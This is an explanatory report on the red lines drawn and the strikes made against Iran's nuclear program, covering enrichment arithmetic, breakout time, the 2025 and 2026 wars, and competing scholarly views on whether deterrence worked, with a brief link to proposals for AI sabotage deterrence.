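# Red lines and military strikes against Iran's nuclear program as a test of deterrence by threatened disruption

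## Uranium enrichment, red lines and the course of events

Iran's nuclear program is a network of mines, conversion works, enrichment plants and reactors. The Iranian government describes it as civilian, but Israel and the United States have long seen it as groundwork for a bomb. For more than a decade, those two governments declared limits on the program and threatened to use force if it crossed them. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and about a week later the United States joined the attack. The two countries went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and that war had not ended by early December 2026.

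This record interests students of deterrence because the threats concerned a technology program, whereas most of the theory was developed around threats to cities and armies. One side told the other, in effect, that it would wreck the machinery if the work went too far. Some strategists now propose a similar arrangement for AI, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). States would deter each other from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, by threatening to sabotage the projects that pursue it. How much the Iranian case supports that idea depends partly on how close Iran was to a bomb at each point, which is first a question of physics.

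### Isotopes, centrifuges and percentages

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two kinds of atom, or isotopes. More than 99% of it is uranium-238, and about 0.7% is uranium-235, which is lighter by three neutrons. The chain reaction in most power reactors and every uranium bomb depends on uranium-235. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemistry does little to separate them. Enrichment instead uses their small difference in weight to raise the share of uranium-235.

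Iran enriches uranium with gas centrifuges. Its technicians first convert the uranium into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when warmed, and feed the gas into a tall cylinder spinning at very high speed. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers pipe many of them together into a cascade, in which each stage sends its richer gas forward to the next stage and its poorer gas back to the previous one. The cascade produces an enriched stream and a waste stream with a lower proportion of uranium-235 than the original gas.

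The enrichment level is the percentage of uranium that is uranium-235, and four levels recur in the dispute over Iran's program. The 2015 nuclear deal capped Iran at 3.67%, a level suited to power reactors. Iran's power reactor at Bushehr burns Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material around the world, classes uranium as highly enriched from 20%, and some research reactors run on fuel just below that level. The highest level Iran has produced in any quantity is 60%. A bomb could technically use such material, but Iran would be unlikely to build one that way, according to *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*, a July 2025 analysis by the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that opposed the attack. Weapons-grade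 uranium is enriched to about 90%.

Enrichment percentages understate how close a country is to weapons-grade uranium, which is enriched to about 90%. A country that has enriched uranium to 3.67% has already done most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and at 60% it has done nearly all of it.

### Why most of the work comes early

Enrichment removes uranium-238, raising the share of uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. That ratio falls to 26 to one at 3.67% enrichment, four to one at 20%, two to three at 60% and one to nine at 90%. For each atom of uranium-235, going from natural uranium to 3.67% removes about 114 atoms of uranium-238, and going from 60% to 90% removes roughly half an atom.

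Engineers put this on an exact footing with a quantity they call separative work. Suppose a plant takes in F kilograms of feed and turns out P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, with uranium-235 fractions x_F, x_P and x_W. No uranium disappears, so F = P + W, and no uranium-235 disappears, so F·x_F = P·x_P + W·x_W. These two equations fix how much feed each kilogram of product needs:

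F / P = (x_P − x_W) / (x_F − x_W)

The separative work is then

SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x / (1 − x)).

The function V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and grows as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. The formula therefore measures how much more separated the isotopes are in the two outgoing streams than in the incoming material. The result is in kilograms, usually called separative work units, and a centrifuge's capacity is the number of these units it can deliver in a year.

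Making one kilogram of 90% uranium from natural uranium (0.711%), with 0.3% left in the waste, takes 218.2 kilograms of feed and produces 217.2 kilograms of waste. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed, so the work is 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 units.

If the feed is 60% uranium and the waste is left at 20%, one kilogram of 90% uranium takes only 1.75 kilograms of feed and leaves 0.75 kilograms of waste. V is 0.081 at 60% and 0.832 at 20%, so the work is 1.758 + 0.624 − 0.142, or about 2.2 units.

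The comparison makes the 60% route look slightly better than it is, because the "waste" at 20% is valuable material that took a good deal of earlier work to produce. A fairer account splits the whole process into four steps and returns the waste of each step as feed for an earlier one. If the last step leaves waste at 20%, the step before it leaves 3.67% and the step before that leaves natural uranium, then nothing is lost and the total is again 193 units, as it must be. The units are divided as follows.

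| Step | Uranium-235 left in the waste | Units per kilogram of 90% uranium | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium to 3.67% | 0.3% | 140.5 | 73% |
| 3.67% to 20% | 0.711% | 42.1 | 22% |
| 20% to 60% | 3.67% | 8.1 | 4% |
| 60% to 90% | 20% | 2.2 | 1% |

A country with enough power-reactor fuel has already done nearly three quarters of the enrichment work for a bomb. With enough 20% uranium it has done about 95%, and with enough 60% uranium about 99%. The exact shares depend somewhat on the chosen waste levels, and a real plant loses some work to imperfect mixing, but the pattern is the same for any reasonable waste levels.

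A stock of enriched uranium is in this sense stored work, and destroying the centrifuges that produced it does not undo that work. The IAEA estimates that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Making that much from natural uranium, again with 0.3% left in the waste, takes about 55,000 units. Enriching all of it to weapons grade, on the assumptions of the second example, would take about 560 more.

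### Breakout time and weaponization

Breakout time is the time a country needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The IAEA's rule of thumb for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount in about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. A plant that delivered 6,000 units of separative work a year would need nearly eleven months to make that amount from natural uranium. Starting from about 49 kilograms of 60% uranium, the same plant would need less than four days, plus whatever time its operators took to rearrange the cascades.

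As a result, Iran's breakout time had fallen to almost nothing by June 2025. The Arms Control Association estimates that Iran could by then have made enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within days and for up to ten within weeks. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) likewise puts the stock of 60% uranium at about ten bombs' worth. The number depends on how much uranium-235 Iran would leave in the waste. The 60-to-90% step worked out above turns 440.9 kilograms into about 252 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for nine bombs by the IAEA's rule. An operator who fed the waste back through the machines would get more.

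A country with weapons-grade uranium must still turn it into a working explosive device, a step called weaponization. It must convert the uranium gas to metal, which the IAEA expects to take one to three weeks once a suitable facility exists. It must also shape the metal into a core and build the explosive package that sets off the chain reaction. To be delivered by missile, the device must be small enough to fit in a warhead and sturdy enough to survive the flight. The Arms Control Association estimates that Iran would have needed some months for a crude device and a year or more for a missile warhead, but notes that estimates vary.

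Public argument about Iran often confuses breakout time, which ends when the weapons-grade uranium is ready, with the time needed to produce a bomb. When the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced the attack of June 2025, he said of an Iranian weapon that "It could be a year. It could be within months." That estimate was for a finished weapon, so it is compatible with a breakout time of a few days. Weaponization is also harder to detect than enrichment, because it can go on in smaller, undeclared workshops. Enrichment to weapons grade needs centrifuges and a stock of uranium, and most of Iran's were at sites that inspectors visited until June 2025.

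Nuclear latency is a state's capacity to build nuclear weapons. It is a matter of degree, and any country with centrifuges and trained physicists has some. A threshold state has enough to build a weapon soon after deciding to, but has not built one. In the Arms Control Association's view, Iran had been a threshold state for more than a year when Israel attacked.

### The parties

Iran belongs to the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, accept inspections, and keep access to peaceful nuclear technology. Iran insists that this access includes a right to enrich uranium, which the treaty does not explicitly mention. Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had the final say over the program for decades, until American and Israeli strikes killed him on the first day of the 2026 war. His son Mojtaba Khamenei succeeded him. Iran's president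 is Masoud Pezeshkian.

Israel has never joined the treaty. Outsiders widely believe it has nuclear weapons, though it does not officially acknowledge them. Israel has the aircraft and intelligence to strike almost anywhere in Iran but, as Davenport points out, no conventional weapon that can destroy the most deeply buried plants.

The United States has a bomb built to destroy deeply buried targets, the massive ordnance penetrator, and used it for the first time in June 2025. It has also been Iran's main negotiating partner. It helped to draft the 2015 deal and left it in 2018, during Donald Trump's first term. In the spring of 2025, with Trump again president, it held five rounds of talks on a replacement. Negotiators had expected to meet for a sixth on 15 June, but Israel began its attack on 13 June.

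The IAEA applies safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which it checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, reports to a board of 35 member states. The agency can count, measure, install cameras and issue warnings, but it cannot force its way in. According to the Associated Press, Iran told the agency in November 2026 that discussions on monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was threatening further attacks.

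Britain, France and Germany negotiated the 2015 deal alongside the United States and stayed in it when Washington left. In 2025 they triggered the procedure that restored United Nations sanctions. In November 2026 they joined the United States in pressing Iran to let inspectors return to the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

### The sites

Three sites matter most. Natanz, in central Iran, was the main enrichment site. Its large underground plant held 102 of the country's 126 installed cascades, and in May 2025 Iran was using 83 of them to enrich uranium to about 5%. A small pilot plant above ground also produced some uranium enriched to 60%.

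Fordow lies deep inside a mountain near Qom. According to the Arms Control Association, the 13 cascades enriching there produced 166 kilograms of 60% uranium in the last quarter before the attack, compared with 19 kilograms from the pilot plant at Natanz. So few cascades could produce so much because most of the separative work goes into the early stages of enrichment, which require a large hall of centrifuges. A much smaller plant can do the rest if it is supplied with uranium that is already enriched. Seven of the Fordow cascades also used an advanced centrifuge, the IR-6, arranged so that operators could switch quickly between enrichment levels.

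Plants at Isfahan (also spelled Esfahan) turned uranium into the gas that centrifuges need. Iran had also built a line there for making uranium metal but had never run it. Tunnels at the complex held some of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, though the amount is uncertain. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a further enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

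### The vocabulary of threats

A red line is a declared limit, with a warning that crossing it will bring a punishment or an attack. Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, drew one in June 2025 when he told an interviewer that "enrichment is the redline". A government can also draw a narrower line, at an enrichment percentage, a quantity of material, the expulsion of inspectors or the assembly of a weapon. The choice determines how early the line is crossed and how easily outsiders can tell.

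Threatened disruption is a threat to damage a rival's technology program if the program passes a set limit. Israel would be making such a threat if it announced that it would bomb any plant where Iran began enriching uranium to 90%. The rival stands to lose the program itself, though an attack that starts with centrifuges may expand beyond the program.

Deterrence means using threats to persuade a rival not to do something. If Iran has made no 90% uranium and the warning just described is meant to keep it from doing so, the warning is an attempt at deterrence, and Iran can comply by carrying on as before. Compellence means using threats to persuade a rival to stop or reverse something it is already doing. Trump attempted it in January 2026, when he warned Iran of a far worse attack unless it agreed to a deal. Strategists generally consider compellence harder, since the target has to change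 course in full view of its enemies and its own public.

In practice, the same demand can shift from deterrence to compellence. A demand that Iran keep its uranium enrichment below 20% is deterrence while Iran is at 5%, but it becomes compellence if Iran goes on to 60%. Much of the disagreement about what the Iranian case shows comes from people having different periods in mind.

Both kinds of threat depend on assurance, the promise implicit in any threat that a rival who complies will not be attacked anyway. Without it, the target has little reason to comply. Pezeshkian raised this problem with an American interviewer in July 2025, when he asked how Iran could know that Israel would not attack again during negotiations.

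A preemptive strike is an attack by a state that believes its enemy is about to attack. The usual example is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force in June 1967, when Egypt had massed troops near the border, although historians still dispute whether Egypt was about to attack. A preventive strike aims to stop a danger that may arise later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 before it had started to operate. Governments have a strong incentive to describe a preventive strike as preemptive, because lawyers are far more willing to excuse an attack that forestalls an imminent one.

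### Dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2002 | An Iranian opposition group exposes undeclared nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. |
| 2003 | Iran halts its organized nuclear weapons project, the AMAD Project. |
| 14 July 2015 | Iran concludes a nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. |
| 8 May 2018 | The United States withdraws from the deal. |
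| April 2021 | Iran begins to enrich uranium to 60%. |
| April 2024 | Iran fires drones and missiles at Israel after an Israeli strike on its consulate in Damascus; Israel strikes back inside Iran. |
| October 2024 | Iran fires ballistic missiles at Israel; Israel bombs military targets in Iran. |
| 12 June 2025 | The IAEA's board finds Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. |
| 13 June 2025 | Israel begins to bomb Iranian nuclear and military sites. |
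| 21 June 2025 | The United States bombs Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan (22 June in Iran). |
| 24 June 2025 | A ceasefire ends what becomes known as the Twelve-Day War. |
| September 2025 | United Nations sanctions on Iran return to force. |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel go to war with Iran; their strikes kill Ali Khamenei. |
| 8 April 2026 | The United States and Iran begin a ceasefire. |
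| 17 June 2026 | Trump and Pezeshkian sign a memorandum to end the war. |
| 8 July 2026 | The ceasefire collapses. |
| Early December 2026 | Clashes continue around the Strait of Hormuz; IAEA inspectors have not returned to the nuclear sites bombed in June 2025, and Iran has not accounted for its 60% uranium. |

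## Three readings of what the case shows

Analysts who accept the dates in that table draw different lessons from it. Some hold that threats and force worked, because they kept Iran from building a bomb for two decades and then took away its ability to build one quickly. Others hold that threats and force failed, because Iran moved closer to a bomb under threat, and after the bombing it still had its 60% enriched uranium and more reason to make a bomb from it. A third group, mostly scholars of coercion, thinks the case is a poor test of deterrence, because Iran had little reason to believe that complying would spare it.

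### The argument that threats and force worked

Iran halted its organized weapons project in 2003 and had still not built a bomb by June 2025, although it was by then a threshold state. Zimmt (2025), in *The Second Imposed War*, a study from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), writes that Khamenei held back from ordering one, apparently because he worried about what it would drag Iran into. On this reading, the threat that mattered was the one against the final step of building a bomb, which Iran never took.

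Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy argues that the United States and Israel waited so long to use force, though it was available all along, because they had frightened themselves. His *Deterrence and Escalation Dynamics with Iran* (2026) traces Iran's military habits to its war with Iraq in the 1980s, which left its leaders determined to avoid another large conventional war. They worked instead in what he calls the gray zone between peace and war, using allied militias and small steps spread out in time and place so that no single step looked like a reason to attack Iran itself. This method suited an opponent that thinks of peace and war as separate conditions and cannot answer every minor provocation around the world.

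Iran's leaders cultivated the opposite image, of a nation that sought martyrdom and would answer any attack with all-out war. American and Israeli officials believed enough of this to hold back even when Iran had issued no warning. Eisenstadt calls this self-deterrence. He contrasts the image with remarks by Hossein Dehghan, a former defense minister who advises Iran's supreme leader. Days after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020, Dehghan said that "we will not enter into an all-out war against the United States." He wanted retaliation that was firm but proportionate.

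Escalation favors Iran's enemies if Iran fears it more than they do and they are stronger at each level of violence. Retaliating against the militias had left Iran unharmed and free to continue, so Eisenstadt recommends punishing Iran directly. He treats the June 2025 war as the test of this approach. Commentators had predicted massive retaliation, hundreds or thousands of American casualties and a regional war. Iran fired more than 500 missiles at Israel and attacked an American base in Qatar with missiles once, and the fighting stopped after twelve days.

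He thinks deterrence does not last. Iran keeps probing, and the effect of each blow wears off, so he would measure success by whether Iran acts less often, with weaker means and against less important targets. That is a sensible but lenient way to judge a long conflict, and it commits the threatening side to strike again whenever Iran rebuilds.

Eisenstadt published this argument on 20 February 2026. He warned that leaders who feared for their survival might lash out without restraint, but added that the losses of June 2025 had greatly reduced their ability to do so. Eight days later the much larger war of 2026 began. Iran struck American and allied positions in several Gulf states and restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied gas exports. Oil rose from $60–70 a barrel to peaks near $140, according to *Why Deterrence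 and Compellence Failed Against Iran*, an analysis published by the Brazilian institute CEBRI. So the claim that force had milder consequences than predicted fits June 2025 but not 2026. The later war bore out Eisenstadt's warning about a cornered regime, but not his view that its losses had greatly reduced its ability to lash out.

The two governments have claimed more than he does. Netanyahu called the June 2025 campaign a "historic victory", and Trump said it had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear program. After the ceasefire of April 2026, the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the second war had achieved all its objectives. These statements are hard to reconcile. On 1 April 2026, nine months after the first campaign, Trump said that Iran had tried to rebuild at a completely different location and had been "right at the doorstep" of a weapon. Yet JINSA's *Iran Baseline Report* (2026)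 points out that the only nuclear sites hit in the 2026 campaign were ones the two countries had already bombed. JINSA, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, promotes close military ties between the United States and Israel.

A more careful version of the argument doesn't depend on the strikes having obliterated the program. *Between A Nuclear Agreement and Active Containment*, published by the Israeli institute INSS after the June 2025 war, judges that Iran is no longer a threshold state but could become one again within one to two years if nobody interferes. It recommends that Israel make clear that a dash for the bomb would endanger the regime. In *Risk and Reward*, Eisenstadt writes that the strikes were a major gamble but ended a situation in which Iran was accumulating highly enriched uranium, resuming weapons research and expanding its missile force. He also answers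 the worry that bombing helps Iranian advocates of a bomb. He argues that their domestic opponents, who would rather keep the option without using it, can make a stronger case too, as long as Israeli intelligence penetrates the program and Israel can sabotage or bomb it. An Iranian leader who expects his enemies to detect and stop a dash for the bomb has good reason not to attempt one.

Supporters of the strikes see a lesson for other countries as well. Matthew Kroenig, whose argument appears in the Atlantic Council's *Kroenig in the Washington Post on President Trump’s nuclear nonproliferation strategy* (2025), writes that Iran spent four decades and an estimated $500 billion on a program that only provoked an attack. He wants the United States to adopt a doctrine of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons by force. RAND's *Raising Costs to Nuclear Proliferators* (2025) is more guarded. It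 argues that Iran may try again because it has invested so much, but that other governments may be easier to deter now that they must consider the military risk.

### The argument that threats and force failed

The critics focus on enrichment. The Arms Control Association recounts that Iran sped up its program in 2019, the year after the United States left the nuclear deal and restored sanctions even though Iran was complying. Iran then raised enrichment from the level used in power reactors to 60% despite continued military threats. Enrichment had stayed low while an agreement limited it, inspectors monitored it and Iran received sanctions relief in return. On this view, the absence of a bomb shows only that Iran's leaders had not decided to build one, and they may have had reasons other than fear of attack.

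The critics also argue that bombing could not repair the failure because the most important parts of the program are hard to bomb. Before the second war, the Arms Control Association conceded in *Renewed U.S. Military Attacks on Iran Not Justified on Nonproliferation Grounds* (2026) that the 2025 strikes had severely disrupted enrichment and that the main sites stood idle. But it added that Iran still had significant quantities of enriched uranium and that its knowledge "cannot be bombed away." Moshe Edri, who heads Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, has also said that Iran's uranium stock lies beyond the IAEA's oversight, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran has several tons of nuclear material outside IAEA's scope*.

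*Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* (2025), published by Just Security in the first days of the June war, predicted that the attack would strengthen the Iranian factions that already favored a bomb, disrupt the talks and keep inspectors away from the sites, so that nobody could confirm where the uranium was. The article also assumed that the United States was unlikely to supply the bombs needed for deeply buried plants, which proved wrong within about a week. Its forecast about inspectors has held, since Iran still keeps them out of the bombed sites.

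Shahin Berenji of the United States Naval War College judges the strikes by Israel's own standard, the Begin doctrine. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Prime Minister Menachem Begin declared that Israel would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction for use against it. Israel applied the doctrine again in 2007, when it bombed a reactor in Syria. In *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability*, Berenji (2025) accepts that both attacks set back young programs. Iran's program was older, scattered around the country and partly deep underground, and Iranian engineers knew how to rebuild it. Berenji therefore sees the strikes on Iran as a tactical success that did not eliminate the program.

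Most of the argument concerns what comes next. Iran had relied on allied militias and missiles to discourage attack, and by mid-2025 Israel had shown that neither could protect it. Iran's position on the nuclear threshold had neither won concessions nor prevented the war. Berenji argues that Iranian officials might therefore decide it was a mistake to stop short of a bomb, especially when they compare the safety of North Korea and Pakistan with the fate of Iraq and Libya. Israel would answer any move toward a bomb with more strikes. Israelis call such periodic attacks "mowing the grass" and have used them against Iran's allies with some success. Using them against a nuclear program requires good information about how much Iran has rebuilt, but the first round of bombing led Iran to shut out the inspectors who had supplied much of that information. Each attack could make the next one harder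 to time and give Iran more reason to work in secret.

Berenji warned in September 2025 that without diplomatic progress another war was only a matter of time, and it came within six months. The other half of the forecast, an Iranian decision to build a bomb, is harder to check and may not have happened. In mid-2026 Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, still described the program as a medium-term risk in *Trump's $100 Billion Iran War Mistake* (Kimball 2026). He interpreted Trump's return to negotiations as an admission that force had not destroyed, and could not destroy, Iran's capacity to build a weapon. He estimated that the second war had already cost the United States more than $100 billion in direct military spending.

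Matthew Bunn of Harvard wrote in *The Odds of Iran Getting the Bomb Likely Just Went Up* that the June 2025 attack had probably destroyed the Iranian faction that wanted the option to build a bomb rather than a bomb itself. Nearly a year later, after the new war, Bunn (2026) wrote in *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities* that he expected it to leave a regime much weaker but more determined to get a deterrent. Kroenig and his critics also draw opposite lessons for other countries. The Arms Control Association argues that governments that watched Iran may conclude that only a finished weapon protects them. *Better Than Nothing Deals*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, says that governments with some nuclear material may become warier of inspection.

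### The argument that the case is a poor test

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) explain in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that coercion needs credible assurances as much as credible threats. If a threat fails when the target had no credible assurance that complying would spare it, the failure is little evidence about threats that the target could have escaped by complying.

Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, has made this argument most fully. His book *The Art of Coercion*, which covers Iran alongside South Africa, Iraq and Libya, argues that targets often defy threats because they expect to suffer whatever they do. He applied this argument to the new war in Brown University's *A nuclear security scholar's take on recent military actions in Iran* (2026). He said that severe sanctions and military threats did bring Iran to serious talks before 2015, but that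 the breakthrough came when American negotiators persuaded Iran that they were willing and able to lift the sanctions and withhold the bombing. The United States left the resulting deal in 2018.

Kelanic and Kavanagh (2025), analysts at Defense Priorities, a Washington group that favors military restraint, applied similar reasoning to Trump in *The real obstacle to peace with Iran*, the day after the June 2025 ceasefire. They wrote that nobody could doubt his threats any more, but that he had twice let military action wreck the talks, first by approving Israel's attack and then by joining it. They argued that harsher ultimatums and hints at regime change could only make Iran less confident that concessions would keep it safe.

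Iranian officials say much the same. President Pezeshkian's question about being attacked in the middle of talks is one example. Another is the claim by the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, recorded by the Arms Control Association, that negotiators had been on the "cusp of a historic breakthrough" when Israel struck. Araghchi had an interest in saying so, but Israel did strike during the negotiations. An Iranian law that took effect in July 2025 made cooperation with the IAEA depend on security guarantees for the country's nuclear sites and scientists. The February 2026 attack also came during negotiations, hours after the Omani mediator had reported significant progress, according to the Arms Control Association's *Illegal U.S.-Israel Attacks Not Justifiable on Nonproliferation Grounds* (2026).

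Washington also could not easily make promises on Israel's behalf. Al Majalla's *Attacks on Iran make a nuclear bomb more likely* observes that Israel was unlikely to join any nuclear agreement. Netanyahu had also told Iranians that his operation was "clearing the path" for the overthrow of their government. Because Israel objected to the regime itself, Iran's leaders would not be safe even if they gave up enrichment.

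A weakness of this argument is that almost any failed threat can be blamed on a missing promise. The argument must also explain Iran's long restraint. Leaders who were sure of being attacked whatever they did would have gained nothing by leaving the bomb unbuilt, so Iran's leaders probably believed for years that holding back made them somewhat safer. The argument therefore seems stronger for the recent American demand that Iran give up enrichment than for the older warning against building a weapon.

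### Where the arguments overlap, and the facts that divide them

The first two arguments are partly compatible, and Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst now at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, supports parts of both. In *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, Brewer (2026) finds that the ability of the United States and Israel to detect and disrupt a dash for the bomb was critical to making Iran hesitate, and that the June strikes removed its near-term option to build one. But he also finds that their military superiority probably drove Iran to advance its program, and that the uranium enriched to 60% survived in tunnels too deep for American bombs. These findings are consistent if threats made the final step to a bomb look dangerous and, for the same reason, made it more valuable for Iran to stay just short of that step.

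The remaining disputes are largely factual. If threats restrained Iran, it should have approached declared limits and then respected them because of the threat, and it matters whether those limits concerned enrichment or only a finished weapon. Eisenstadt's argument depends on Israeli and American intelligence being good enough to detect a dash for a weapon in time, even without inspectors, whereas Berenji expects each attack to make the program harder to monitor. Pauly's argument depends on what Iranian leaders believed would happen to them if they complied, which may have differed between 2015 and 2025.

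Another question is how near Iran was to a weapon in June 2025, which depends on whether its leaders had decided to build one as well as on how fast its centrifuges could enrich uranium. A further question is how much time the bombing gained. The answer could differ greatly depending on whether one counts the years needed to rebuild Natanz and Fordow or the time a small hidden plant would need to turn the surviving uranium into material for one bomb.

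## Where the lines were drawn and whether Iran stopped at them

If a threat restrains a rival, the rival should advance toward the declared limit and stop short of it, giving something up by doing so. Iran did this at a few of the limits that Israel, the United States and European governments declared. It crossed most of the others, usually without being attacked, and the governments that had set them then set new ones further along.

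| Date | Limit | Who drew it | Threatened response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2009 | Any enrichment | Israel, the United States, the UN Security Council | Sanctions and hints of force | Iran crossed it in 2006; later lines replaced it |
| 2000s onward | A nuclear weapon | The United States | Force, as one of "all options" | Held |
| September 2012 | One bomb's worth of 20% uranium | Israel | An Israeli attack, by implication | Held at first; Iran passed it by 2021 without a strike |
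| July 2015 | The caps in the nuclear deal | Iran and the other parties | Return of sanctions | Held until 2019, then crossed without a strike |
| 2019 | Any cut in a one-year breakout time | The United States | A severe but unspecified response | Crossed without a strike |
| 2023 | Weapons-grade enrichment | Britain, France and Germany | Return of UN sanctions | Held, apart from traces near 84% |
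| 2025 | Any enrichment | The United States | Bombing | Iran refused; Israel and the United States attacked |
| 2026 | A long pause, and surrender of the 60% uranium | The United States | Further attacks | No agreement by early December |

### The early lines against enrichment

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, lists the early Israeli lines in Foreign Policy's *Red Lines in the Sand* (2012). In 2004 Prime Minister Ariel Sharon set the limit at the "technical capability" to run an enrichment plant. As Iran approached that point, his defense minister moved the limit to enrichment itself. Iran then began to enrich, and in 2006 the next prime minister, Ehud Olmert, moved the limit again, to enrichment "beyond a limited number of cascades." Iran later accumulated enough low-enriched uranium for one bomb, then for half a dozen, and started enriching to 20%. Israel had also called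 Iran's possession of a civilian power reactor "unacceptable," and its foreign ministry called the reactor "totally unacceptable" when it started up.

The United States retreated in much the same way. According to *A New Red Line For Iran* (Allison, 2009), George W. Bush's administration insisted for eight years that it would never let Iran develop the ability to enrich uranium. The Security Council demanded in three unanimous resolutions that Iran suspend enrichment. Iran had suspended it once, from late 2003, under an agreement with Britain, France and Germany, but resumed in early 2006. By April it had enriched uranium to the level used in power reactors, in a single cascade of 164 centrifuges, far too few to make a bomb in any reasonable time.

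Such a small step is hard to punish with a war. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) treats a crisis as a search for gaps to exploit, whereas scholars usually treat it as a contest of resolve in which each side tries to convince the other that it will fight. In a fait accompli, one state takes something it wants without asking and leaves its rival to accept the loss or start a fight. Altman found that states gain territory this way far more often than by pressing a rival to hand it over. Two thirds of the land grabs since 1918 targeted a gray area, such as an ambiguous stretch of border or an island between two countries.

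Altman and Nicholas Miller extended the argument to nuclear programs in *Red Lines in Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2017). In their theory a line can be weak in four ways:

- It is arbitrary if nothing sets the chosen point apart from a point slightly further on.
- It is imprecise if the two sides cannot tell exactly where it lies.
- It is unverifiable if outsiders would struggle to detect a crossing.
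- It is incomplete if it leaves open another route to the same goal.

Olmert's "limited number of cascades" was imprecise and arbitrary, since nobody would go to war over one more cascade. A ban on all enrichment was a more natural line, but once Iran had begun enriching on a small scale, the ban didn't indicate how much enrichment would bring an attack.

Many students of coercion therefore favor clear demands. But a clear line may lead the opponent to infer that everything short of it is permitted, and it leaves the opponent to decide when to go further. Herzog (2012) described this drawback in *Beyond the Red Line*, a few weeks after Israel drew its best-known red line.

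### A bomb's worth of 20% uranium

On 27 September 2012 Netanyahu held up a cartoon of a bomb at the UN General Assembly and drew a red line across it with a marker. He divided the production of bomb material into low, medium and high enrichment stages, and put the line before the end of the medium stage. He said Iran had finished the low stage and was "70% of the way there." Enriching uranium to 3.67% takes 73% of the separative work needed for bomb material, which is close to his figure. He expected Iran to finish the medium stage by the spring or summer of 2013.

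In the speech, printed in the Washington Examiner's *Full Text of Netanyahu’s U.N. Address* (2012), Netanyahu also argued for drawing the line at enrichment. He reasoned that Iran could build a detonator in a classroom-sized workshop that Israel might never find, while enrichment took thousands of centrifuges in large plants that Israel could see and bomb. In Altman and Miller's terms, he accepted a somewhat arbitrary line so that it would be verifiable. He said, "I believe that faced with a clear red line, Iran will back down."

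Netanyahu named no quantity and did not say what would happen if Iran crossed the line. Analysts took it as a threat that Israel would attack if Iran accumulated 240 to 250 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 20%. About a third of that weight is fluorine, but further enrichment would yield enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Herzog's worry about permission also proved justified. Allison observed that Netanyahu, by conceding that Iran was months away from the line, ended speculation that Israel might attack before the American election that November.

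Iran kept enriching to 20% but stayed under Netanyahu's line by turning much of the gas into uranium oxide, a solid used in fuel plates for a research reactor in Tehran. Centrifuges cannot enrich oxide, so analysts did not count it toward the line. By May 2013 Iran had made 324 kilograms of 20% gas, according to the Arms Control Association's *Cliff Notes on the May 2013 IAEA Report on Iran*, but it had converted 142 kilograms and held 182. Its total output had passed 250 kilograms before February, so without the conversion Iran would have crossed the line sooner than Netanyahu predicted.

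The pace of conversion suggests that Iran may have been limiting its stock of gas on purpose. Between the IAEA's reports of February and May 2013, Iran made 44 kilograms and the stock grew by 15, so it converted about two thirds of the new material. Over the next three months, by the Iran Times' figures, it made another 49 kilograms and the stock grew by only 4, to 186, which means it converted more than nine tenths. The newspaper added that the Tehran reactor already had all the fuel it needed and that Iran had not explained why it kept making more. Mark Hibbs, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, offered Ynetnews an explanation in November 2013: "Iran does not want to provoke Israel to attack Iran."

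Part of the record fits that explanation less well. The Express Tribune reported that conversion began in late 2011, almost a year before Netanyahu's speech, so his line cannot have been the original reason for it. Conversion also stopped between August and November 2013, partly for maintenance. According to NDTV (2013), Iran's foreign ministry openly confirmed the work. At the time, Iran faced a presidential election and wanted to keep negotiations alive, so its government might have avoided a crisis even if it thought an Israeli attack unlikely.

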